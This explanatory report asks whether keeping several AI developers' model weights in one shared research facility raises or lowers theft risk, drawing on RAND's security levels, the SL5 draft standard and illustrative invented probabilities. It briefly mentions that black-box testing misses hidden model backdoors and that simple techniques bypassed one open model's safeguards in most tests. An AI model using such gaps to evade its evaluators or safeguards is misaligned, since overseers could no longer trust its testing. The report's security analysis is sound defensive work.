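# Keeping several AI developers' model weights in one facility: does it raise or lower the risk of theft?

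## What it means to keep several companies' model weights in one place

The companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights of their leading models private. The public can use these models through a chat page or a programming interface, but outside researchers can study a model's internals only as far as the company allows. A shared host would be one organisation that keeps copies of several competing companies' models in one facility, where outsiders could study them. Keeping the models together might let a thief steal them all at once, but it might also make them safer, because one facility can afford better security than many. Whether it would raise or lower the risk of theft depends heavily on what the shared host would replace.

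### What a thief gets

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts bit by bit until the model gives useful answers. The research organisation RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. They are the product of nearly everything expensive about making it, including computing time, data and clever methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND's judgement that in some cases, though not all, a malicious actor with the weights could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, a requirement that some amateurs could not meet but any major state could.

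A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Most of the developer's control comes from the fact that every request passes through systems it oversees, where it can log the request, block it with a filter, close the account behind it, or fix a flaw for all users at once. None of this works on a stolen copy running on the thief's own hardware, and nobody can recall the copy. It may still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but a thief can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Bengio and colleagues argue that stolen weights pose dangers similar to those of weights a developer has published for anyone to download, but potentially without any of the mitigations, and that a thief isn't constrained by a reputation or a legal department.

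Model weights are files, so a thief can steal them by copying them, which leaves the originals in place and the developer's service running as before. The only traces are indirect, such as an unusual login or a large transfer of data out of the building, and they help only if somebody has recorded them and checks the records. A company may therefore not discover the theft until months later, if at all.

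Stolen weights lose value with time. Bengio and colleagues estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models with published weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months for closed models that the public can use. A stolen copy of last year's model may therefore be worth little. A host that held only older models would be a much less attractive target, but also less useful to researchers, who mostly care about new ones.

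### Why researchers want more than a query box

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an outsider can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and often the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the outsider's own data. White-box access adds the model's internal activity as it works (its activations), the signals used to adjust it during training (its gradients), and fine-tuning towards any goal the outsider specifies.

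Each step lets researchers find things they would otherwise miss. Someone who can only ask questions and read the answers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss a dangerous ability that appears only under an unusual prompt. Charnock and colleagues report that such black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Word probabilities let an evaluator measure how likely a bad answer is without asking thousands of times and counting. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the model doesn't normally show, which gives a better idea of the worst it could do. With white-box access, researchers can intervene directly on the model's internal activity and look for patterns that correspond to, say, lying.

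Outside evaluators get little access in practice. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The forum essay *Model access for third-parties*, from mid-2026, is mainly about outsiders being able to use the best models for their own work. In a reply relevant to a shared host, a commenter argues that fine-tuning and a view of the internals matter much more to people who want to study a model.

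A shared host could supply that depth in one place. Researchers could run the same test on several companies' models under the same conditions, without negotiating a separate deal for each. The host could keep an old model available after its developer had moved on, so that others could repeat an experiment. It could also take work off the developers, who may lack the staff to set up safeguards for visitors, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They also note that evaluators who work for several companies can unintentionally carry one firm's know-how to another. A shared host would face this commercial problem permanently, because it would always be working with several companies.

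Deep access does not strictly require a developer to hand over its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, includes the ability to read the weights in white-box access. But Charnock and colleagues stress that a developer can offer much of the same depth through an interface, with the weights staying on its own servers, or by inviting researchers to its premises. If that works well enough, the case for any outside host gets weaker. Even through an interface, though, researchers have worked out parts of a model's internal structure from the word probabilities it returns, and access to activations and gradients makes such reconstruction easier. Both arrangements also leave the developer in charge of who gets in and for how long, which is a large part of what outsiders complain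 about.

### One prize or one defence

The case against pooling is that a thief has to succeed only once. If five companies' weights sit in the same facility, one software flaw, stolen key or bribed employee may expose all five. That is a common failure, and the resulting theft of several developers' models in a single break-in is a joint loss. The larger prize could also attract more capable thieves. An intelligence service that would never assign its best team to stealing one company's research copy might well do so for five. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggests that evaluators might already want to keep quiet about special access because it makes them a target for hackers and spies. Others in the thread did not think this was a good enough reason for silence, but a host could be a more attractive target than those evaluators because it would hold the models themselves,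 not just access keys.

The case for pooling starts with the expense of good security, much of which is the same whether a building holds one model or five. Either way, it needs guards, vetted staff, round-the-clock network monitoring and hardware from vetted suppliers. If the budget is split five ways, the result will probably be five mediocre defences. A strong attacker may defeat all five, in which case keeping the models apart adds very little protection. Bengio and colleagues lend this argument some support, writing that closing the current gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, personnel and facilities, that some of the work would take years, and that private companies may lack the resources to do it alone. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. A single host with government backing might get both the money and the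 intelligence, while a dozen small hosts probably would not.

A pooled site can be harder to break into, but a successful break-in can also do more damage. Whether pooling raises or lowers the overall risk depends on how likely a break-in is, how strong an attacker the site must withstand (RAND grades defences on a five-step scale by this measure), and whether the host's design stops a thief who gets one company's weights from reaching the others.

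### What pooling should be compared with

There are four arrangements to choose between, and the answer changes with the pair. Suppose five developers are involved, each with one model.

| Arrangement | Extra copies of weights | What one break-in at a research site could take |
|---|---|---|
| No outside host | None | Nothing: researchers work through the developers' own systems |
| Copies handed to individual researchers | 20, if each developer supplies four research groups | Up to five models, if one group holds all five |
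| Separate hosts | 5, in five facilities | One model, unless the facilities share a flaw, supplier or key |
| One shared host | 5, in one facility | Up to five models |

A developer needs its weights to run its business, so it will send a research host a copy and keep its own. A thief who wants that company's model can then go after either copy, and will presumably pick the one that is easier to steal. A research deposit by itself therefore cannot make a model safer, and any real host adds some risk.

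A shared host raises the risk of theft compared with having no outside host. How much it raises the risk, and whether the research justifies the added risk, are still open to debate. The only exception is a host that replaces a riskier arrangement. For example, if outsiders currently do work that needs deep access to a model inside the developer's own network, moving them to a separate building might protect the developer's main copy of the weights from a careless or dishonest visitor.

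Pooling the weights in one facility looks much safer than giving copies to individual researchers. Twenty copies on university and non-profit machines would each need guarding, mostly by people whose main job is something else. Several models could also still be stolen together, because a research group that collects all five is holding them in one place without a shared facility's security.

The hard comparison is between one shared facility and five separate hosts. Both arrangements create five extra copies of the weights, so the number of copies doesn't favour either. The shared facility offers a thief more to steal in one place, but it can be better defended. Separate hosts that rent machines from the same cloud company, or run the same access software, may also be vulnerable to the same attack.

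The shared host in this comparison still seems to be hypothetical. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, describe a field in which government institutes and evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test developers' models. The UK institute alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. They mention no neutral facility that holds several developers' closed weights for research. One could exist without publicity, but there is no known track record to judge from.

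### Known thefts so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true of the leading developers a year later, since news coverage up to early December 2026 has reported no confirmed theft of their closed weights. The break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models.

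Breaches at Fireworks AI, a smaller company, closely resemble the kind of theft this report considers. The Californian firm is a commercial shared host that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, criminals broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, used that access to enter the machines, and ran their own job. Fireworks later said the attackers had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site DoNews, specifies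 unfinished model weights.

Someone has probably taken privately held weights from a host, though these were customers' half-trained models, far from a leading lab's flagship model. 杨 reports that Fireworks' first notice, on 9 October, said there was no sign that model data had leaked. The corrected list did not come until a month later, after an outside security firm had investigated. 杨 describes the attackers as a gang seeking access tokens, which it could resell to people who want to run AI at someone else's expense, so they do not seem to have been looking for models.

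The damage also spread beyond the host. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that a stolen Fireworks key began a chain of intrusions at the coding company Cursor, a Fireworks customer. The chain ended with a malicious copy of a popular programming tool in Cursor's online marketplace, exposing up to 5,000 developers. A research host that held valid keys to its depositors' systems would give attackers a similar route back to the original weights.

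Distillation imitates a model without stealing its weights. A rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Because the questions can go through the ordinary public interface, the location of the weights makes little difference to distillation.

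The lack of a confirmed theft from a leading lab is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services can say how often such attackers have tried, so any estimate of the chance of a break-in, at a shared host or anywhere else, depends on judgement.

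## The argument over a single Western AI project, worked through with numbers

The closest published argument concerns a much bigger merger than a research host. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They consider what would happen if the Western companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can) became a single project. They call the piece a rough research note, and most of it deals with international racing and political power. They lean against merging, mainly because they fear concentrated power. But their few paragraphs on security raise most of the considerations that matter for a shared host.

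### Would a merged project be harder to steal from?

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail than several projects, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would have more money for security than any one of the companies it replaced. It would also probably work closely with the US government, which could give it the best protection the state has. Hadshar and Davidson think merging would make the weights harder to steal if nothing else changed.

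But a single national project might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. Some of the exposure also grows with size, because a larger project gives spies more employees to recruit and more buildings to enter. A merged project much larger than the old companies combined could therefore have more weak points than they had in total. Companies could also get better security without merging. The government could provide strong protection to several companies or require it of them, and research might lower the price for everyone.

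Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the weights of a single project would be harder to steal, that thieves would want them more, and that "it's not clear how these balance out".

They are a little more confident about which thieves a merger would stop. A harder target rules out the attackers with the least skill and money. China is among the most capable attackers, and a merged American project would give it more reason to try because China would fear losing the race. So they expect merging to protect the weights better against the many weaker groups that might misuse them than against China.

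### What readers objected to

Hadshar and Davidson also posted the piece on the forum LessWrong, as *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, and several readers questioned the security argument. One didn't see why a merged project would have a larger attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker might get in. The reader argued that if total staff and equipment stayed the same, the surface should shrink, because there would be one set of software libraries to check instead of three slightly different sets. The reply was that the total probably wouldn't stay the same. For example, three labs might have 100 employees each, and a government determined to beat China might turn them into a project with 1,000.

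For a research host, the reader's version seems closer to the truth. The same outsiders would study the same models whether one facility held them or three did, and a shared host would need only one access system. The exception is the risk from visiting researchers. If 50 work at each of three separate hosts, a dishonest one can reach only one model. If all 150 work in one building with all three models, each of them is already inside the outer defences around all three, so preventing theft depends heavily on the barriers between models.

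A second reader thought the comparison was wrong. Hadshar and Davidson had compared a merged project with separate projects at the same date, when the merged one would presumably have the more capable model. The reader argued that at a fixed level of capability, the incentive to steal is the same and the security is better, so merging should reduce theft. The reply was that China might also take the merger as a sign that AGI mattered most, and try much harder to steal it. The reader found this plausible but thought "motivation" was a better word than "incentive", and Hadshar and Davidson changed the text.

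This objection is stronger for a research host, because gathering copies in one building doesn't train a new model or improve an existing one. A research facility is also a much weaker signal than a national AGI project. If a shared host attracts stronger attacks than separate hosts would, that will mostly be because it holds several models.

Another reader doubted that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because overall security "ends up being that of the weakest link" and more projects would mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. Someone replied that several projects don't need to match a single one, as long as each is secure enough for the danger involved. The person who replied expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and maybe SL5, the top two levels on RAND's five-level scale of defences.

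If a government can properly defend five sites, the best argument for pooling weights in one facility becomes much weaker, at least for a handful of developers. But that estimate came without a costing, and in the original piece Hadshar and Davidson say they are not experts on whether the government could secure multiple projects.

### A merger removes copies and a research host adds them

In a footnote to *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson explain that centralising means either merging all the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. Both options leave fewer places to steal from. A research host adds a second copy of each developer's weights and leaves the developer's own copy where it was, so their argument doesn't apply to it directly.

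Nobody knows the real probabilities, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose three developers have one leading model each, and each developer has a 5% chance per year of having the weights stolen from its own systems. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer suffers a theft in a given year is 14.3%. Merging the three into one project with one model would lower that chance to 5%, even if security didn't improve. The merged project's risk could nearly triple before a theft became more likely than it was with three separate developers.

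A research host has no such margin, because the developers keep their own copies, which still carry a 5% yearly risk of theft. Suppose three separate hosts each hold one developer's model and face a 4% yearly risk. The chance that both copies of a model stay safe for the year is 0.95 × 0.96, or 91.2%. Each model therefore has an 8.8% chance of being stolen, for an average of 0.264 models stolen a year. If a shared host were better defended and had a 2% risk, each model's chance of being stolen would be 6.9%, for an average of 0.207 a year.

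| Arrangement (invented figures) | Average number of models stolen per year | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing at least two | Chance of losing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside host | 0.150 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Three separate hosts, 4% risk each | 0.264 | 24.1% | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| One shared host, 2% risk | 0.207 | 16.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Compared with separate hosts, the shared host cuts the average number of thefts by about a fifth but makes the loss of all three models roughly thirty times as likely. Stealing all three from separate hosts takes three successful thefts in the same year. At the shared host, one break-in is enough, so nearly all of that 2.0% is joint loss. To match the separate hosts' 0.07% chance of losing all three, the shared host would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.06%, roughly one-seventieth of the risk at each separate host.

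The difference is much smaller if losing two models is already a disaster. The chance of that is 2.2% with separate hosts and 2.7% with a shared one. Given how rough the inputs are, that gap is hardly a reason to choose one design over the other.

The 0.07% chance of losing everything with separate hosts also assumes that their risks are independent, which may not hold if they share a cloud company or access software. Suppose half of each host's 4% risk comes from flaws that would open all three at once. The average number of thefts stays at 0.264, but the chance of losing everything rises to 2.0%, the same as at the shared host. Separate hosts would then lead to more thefts on average without reducing the risk of joint loss. Arguing for separate hosts because they avoid joint loss therefore requires evidence that they don't share suppliers or software.

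### What a pooled budget buys

The example assumed that the shared host would be safer. To test whether that is reasonable, suppose the yearly chance of a break-in is 0.4/(1 + z/10), a formula that is also invented, where z is the yearly security budget in millions of dollars. With no spending, the risk is 40%. With $90 million a year, it is 4%, as at each separate host. Pooling three such budgets gives the shared host $270 million a year, which lowers the risk to 1.4%.

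The first $90 million cuts the risk of theft by 36 percentage points, and the next $180 million cuts it by fewer than three. Each separate host is still 2.8 times as likely to suffer a theft as the pooled one. But if the pooled host's larger prize attracts attacks that are 2.8 times as likely to succeed, its risk returns to 4%. The average number of models stolen is then the same as with separate hosts, and the chance of losing all three at once is 4%.

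Money alone would not eliminate the joint loss. On this curve, a shared host would have to spend about $7 billion a year to match the independent separate hosts' 0.07% chance of total loss.

The formula belongs to a family from the best-known economic model of security spending, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb introduced in 2002. Their model uses the vulnerability v, which is the chance of a breach under current conditions, and the loss L if the breach happens. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that the expected loss before any new spending is v times L. Spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The owner should keep spending until another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates the model's best-known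 result, that the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss for the two types of curve Gordon and Loeb used to relate spending to the chance of a breach.

With the invented curve, the right budget for a host is $90 million if the theft of one model would cost $2.5 billion. If losing three models would cost $7.5 billion, the right budget for a shared host is about $163 million, well below the $270 million that the three separate hosts spend in total. The shared host's yearly risk of theft is then 2.3%. Spending and expected losses together come to $570 million a year for the three separate hosts and $336 million for the shared host.

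The Gordon-Loeb model gives quite strong support for pooling, but it also suggests that a sensible shared host would keep some of the savings rather than spend them all on defence, so a developer deciding whether to deposit its weights should probably ask for the security budget in writing.

But this model leaves out the premise of the case against pooling, which is that thieves are more likely to attack when there is more to steal. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. In that model, it can be rational for a defender to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and the Gordon-Loeb budget is too low over a broad range of starting vulnerabilities.

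A simple contest shows what a reacting thief does to a shared host. Let the chance of a break-in be the thief's spending divided by the total that thief and defender spend. One model is worth $400 million to the thief, and its host spends $100 million on defence. The thief's best response is to spend $100 million as well, which gives a 50% chance of success. (The percentages are high because the contest is so simple. What matters is how they change.)

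If three hosts pool their models and defence budgets, so that the combined prize is worth $1.2 billion and the combined budget is $300 million, the thief's best response is to spend $300 million, and the chance of success is still 50%. Pooling hasn't made theft less likely, and a successful thief now gets three models instead of one. But if the second and third models add only $100 million each, so that the whole collection is worth $600 million, the thief spends about $124 million and succeeds 29% of the time. If the extra models add no value, the thief succeeds 13% of the time.

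Hadshar and Davidson could not settle whether the larger prize or the larger defence budget would have more effect. In this contest, the two effects cancel when the prize grows as fast as the budget, and pooling makes a break-in less likely when the prize grows more slowly. The real contest won't be this simple, but the value of a second stolen model clearly matters a great deal.

### Which target a thief would choose

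The calculation so far adds the risks at home and at the host, as if different thieves were working on each. A single thief with the resources for one operation would have to choose a target. If every operation takes the same resources, a sensible thief would choose the target where the chance of success multiplied by the value of what is inside is highest.

If the shared host is at 2% and a developer is at 5%, a thief should prefer the host only if its contents are worth more than 2.5 times a single model. With three models stored there, the second and third would each have to add more than three quarters of the value of the first. With five, each extra model would have to add only more than three eighths. A host that keeps adding models without improving its defences will eventually become the best target, even if the later models add fairly little value.

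With the pooled budget and its 1.4% risk, the threshold is 3.5 times the value of one model. Three models can't reach that unless they are worth more together than apart, so a thief who thinks this way would attack a developer rather than the host. In that case, the research copies add little to the danger from this particular thief.

The developer's own systems probably hold other things worth stealing, such as training code, research plans and unreleased models, which makes them an even more attractive target.

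All of this assumes that the host is harder to rob than the developers, which is optimistic for a new organisation with many visitors. A large AI company has a security team that has been at work for years. If a theft attempt had a 1% chance of success against the developer and a 2% chance against the host, the thief would prefer the host even if it held only that developer's model. The argument also assumes that both cost the same to attack, but a better-defended target usually costs more. Accounting for that difference would strengthen the case for a well-defended host and further weaken the case for a badly defended one.

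### How much a second model adds

The damage also depends on how much harm each theft after the first in a year adds, which could be a fraction or a multiple of the harm from the first. If every stolen model adds the same harm, only the average number of thefts matters, and the shared host does better, with 0.207 a year against 0.264. If the second and third models add no harm, only the chance of losing at least one matters, and the shared host does better by a wider margin, 16.0% against 24.1%.

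With these numbers, separate hosts lead to less expected harm only if each extra stolen model does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as the first. If each extra model does less harm than the first, pooling leads to less expected harm even when the shared host is no better defended than the separate ones, provided it attracts no stronger attacks, because the same average number of thefts is concentrated in fewer years.

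This result is surprising because losing all the models at once seems like the obvious objection to pooling them. The objection is strong only if the models are worth much more together than apart, or if a thief having all of them would cause some uniquely serious harm. That could be true if, for example, the defenders would have relied on one uncompromised model to protect themselves against the others. But it would need a separate argument, because losing three models instead of one doesn't show it.

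Rival models are largely substitutes. They all write code, answer questions and run as agents, so a spy agency that has stolen the best one has limited use for the third best. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models keep improving, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If most of the value lies in the best model, five models together are worth not much more than that one alone.

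A thief who successfully steals every model from a shared host is sure to get the best one. A thief who targets a single developer may not, because a serious operation may take months and the leader may change in that time. Suppose the best of three models is worth 100 to the thief and the other two are worth 60 each. Picking one developer at random yields 73 on average, while the host always yields at least 100. That certainty makes the host worth about 1.4 times a random pick, well short of the 2.5 times needed to make the thief prefer it. For certainty alone to reach 2.5, the runners-up would have to be worth no more than a tenth of the leader, and the thief would have to have no idea who was ahead.

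The behaviour of Chinese firms accused of distilling American models provides some evidence on the other side. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that these firms try to extract the best abilities of each leading American model. The agencies list twelve models, from four companies, that DeepSeek used. But sending questions to another model costs little, and the agencies also report that the firms spread their activity across providers to avoid detection. The firms' behaviour therefore shows that a second model has some value to a rival developer, but not that it is worth another break-in.

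The answer also depends on what the thief wants. An intelligence service that wants a capable model can do most of its work with a single model. If it wants to find inputs that make American products misbehave, it would want the weights of every product, though attacks found on one model sometimes work on another. A gang planning extortion could demand a ransom from each developer, so the values of the stolen weights would add up, as the values of many customers' coins do for a thief who robs a cryptocurrency exchange.

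This slightly favours pooling. The extortionists, who have the most to gain from breaking into a shared host, are probably among the weaker attackers, and Hadshar and Davidson's argument suggests that better defences keep out weaker attackers first. The spies who could still get in have less use for the second and third models, but they may also do the most harm with the first.

### What a thief could download instead

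A thief gains only what the stolen models offer beyond those anyone can download, however many models a host holds. Raschka calculated the gap of about three months by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index where the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

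The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. The gap for hacking ability is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a gap of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the leading open model. Earlier that year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared older open models with closed ones and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

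A thief who steals a newly released model therefore gets roughly three to seven months of advantage over people who wait. If the research copy reaches the host a month after release and the theft takes another month, a thief with a three-month gap has about one month left before a free model catches up. A hacking gang with a gap of six or seven months has about four or five months left. Few criminals would mount an expensive operation for that, though a state in a hurry might.

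GLM-5.3 is a good example of how quickly the advantage can disappear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. The company released it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, including criminals, also had strong abilities of this kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

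Between April and September, however, no such download existed, and the Mythos weights would have been very valuable to an attacker. A host that received models like this before general release would hold much more valuable weights than one that received them afterwards. Raschka's gap understates that value because it starts on the day a closed model became publicly available, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Unfortunately, dangerous unreleased models are also the ones that outside evaluators have the best reasons to study.

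### Distillation as a cheaper route

Distillation gives a rival company another reason not to break in. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe campaigns since at least late 2024 that drew billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models over millions of requests. Some requests went through resellers that hid the users' identities, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies say the firms saved time and money in training. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the distilled data.

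Distilling a model is cheap and carries little risk compared with planting a spy in a guarded facility. The copy is imperfect, and a distiller has to wait until the original is available to query, but the copy can be good enough to compete. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which by Raschka's count was only 95 days behind the closed models when it came out.

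If American companies follow the agencies' advice to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, open-weight models will probably fall further behind. Stolen weights would then stay valuable for longer, and a firm that had relied on distillation would have more reason to want the weights themselves. A shared host would also have to watch for distillation by its own visitors, because a researcher who can send unlimited questions and see the probability of every possible next word can collect better training data than any customer with a subscription, and from several companies' models at once.

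## RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft standard

The previous section used made-up break-in rates because nobody knows the real ones. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a rougher measure, a scale that grades defences by the strongest attacker they should stop.

The report's team interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to staging an armed break-in. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods. The experts estimated how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC for "operational capacity"). Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the set of defences that should stop the attacker class with the same number.

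Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting secret training methods, reuse the same classes, with these rough limits on a single operation:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Assumed staff, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
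| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with much less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Attackers in the top class also have expertise years ahead of public research, access to networks built up over decades, and state powers such as intercepting communications. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their operations. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

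The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A shared host could attract stronger attackers by being worth one of those few OC5 operations. An SL4 building should usually protect one company's research copy if that copy is worth only an OC4 operation. But five companies' copies together might be worth an OC5 operation, and protecting them would then require SL5, which RAND in 2024 considered impossible to achieve.

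### Fewer copies, but no extra ones

Starting at SL2, RAND advises companies to gather all copies of their weights on a few systems that control and record access. At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people are able to make one.

This advice is to one company about its own copies, so it is not an argument for pooling. Moving weights from ten servers to two gives a company fewer places to guard, but sending a copy to a research host adds one in a building the company doesn't control. "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" is one of the 38 attack routes, and Nevo keeps it on a later version of the list in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. One of RAND's examples is Uber, where attackers found backups of user data in a less secure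 system outside the main service.

The advice is a reason not to give copies to many research groups, but it isn't enough to decide between one shared host and five separate ones, because both involve the same number of copies.

Some of RAND's rules seem to forbid an outside host. At SL3, no third-party service has access to the weights, and the machines that store them are not shared with other organisations. At SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected system around them. A shared host could give each developer its own machines, but it would still be a third party. RAND isn't entirely consistent, because its report also covers models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. The report describes the levels as a guide rather than a compliance regime. Still, a developer that claims to be at SL3 or SL4 would need to explain how storing its weights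 with an outside host fits with that claim.

SL2's threat model excludes insiders. A research host exists to give outsiders inside access, so SL3 is the lowest level that makes sense for one.

### How many people to trust

Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, illustrated the insider problem in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) by imagining a company with 50 employees who can read the weights. If each has a 98% chance of not stealing them, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

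The same calculation works for comparing separate hosts with a shared one. Suppose every site needs ten people with full access and has an 18% chance of a leak. Five separate hosts, with one model each, need 50 such people and lose 0.9 models on average. A shared host needs only ten, but a leak there could mean losing all five models, so the average loss is also 0.9.

Pooling helps only if the host, needing fewer staff, chooses them more carefully. If it can find ten people who are each 99% certain to be honest, the chance of a leak falls to just under 10% and the average loss to about 0.5 models. Nobody can measure honesty that precisely, but checking ten people thoroughly is easier than checking 50. The host could also prevent one insider from taking everything by giving each person access to only one developer's model, but then it would need 50 people again.

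### What an SL5 building would contain

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. The draft is meant for AI companies that are close to automating their own research, but a shared host trying to keep out the same attackers would face most of the same problems.

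The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one maker's product doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains the weight enclaves, which are isolated zones for the systems that use the weights directly. Training, running the model, fine-tuning and research on its internals happen there. Each enclave has to fit within one facility. A company may have several enclaves in different places, but it can't connect them directly by network, and it has to use encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the outgoing data limit.

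The one-facility rule keeps each protected zone, or enclave, within a single site. It doesn't mean that rival companies should put their models in the same building. Five developers could have five enclaves in one building or in five separate buildings.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Weights are very large files, and most legitimate results are much smaller, so a slow enough connection makes it impractical to steal the weights even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues treat this limit as the last barrier if everything else fails.

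Two authorised people must approve any important operation on the weights, and at least one must come from the highest of five vetting tiers. Only people in that tier can enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone fills in a long background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The top two tiers also require interviews with the person and their references.

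The building follows the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. It has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and entrances with two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a spy could use to work out what the computers are processing. The racks holding the weights need their own shielding, strong enough to cut the power of these signals by a factor of ten billion. Phones, cameras and wireless devices must be left outside.

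### Which costs sharing would reduce

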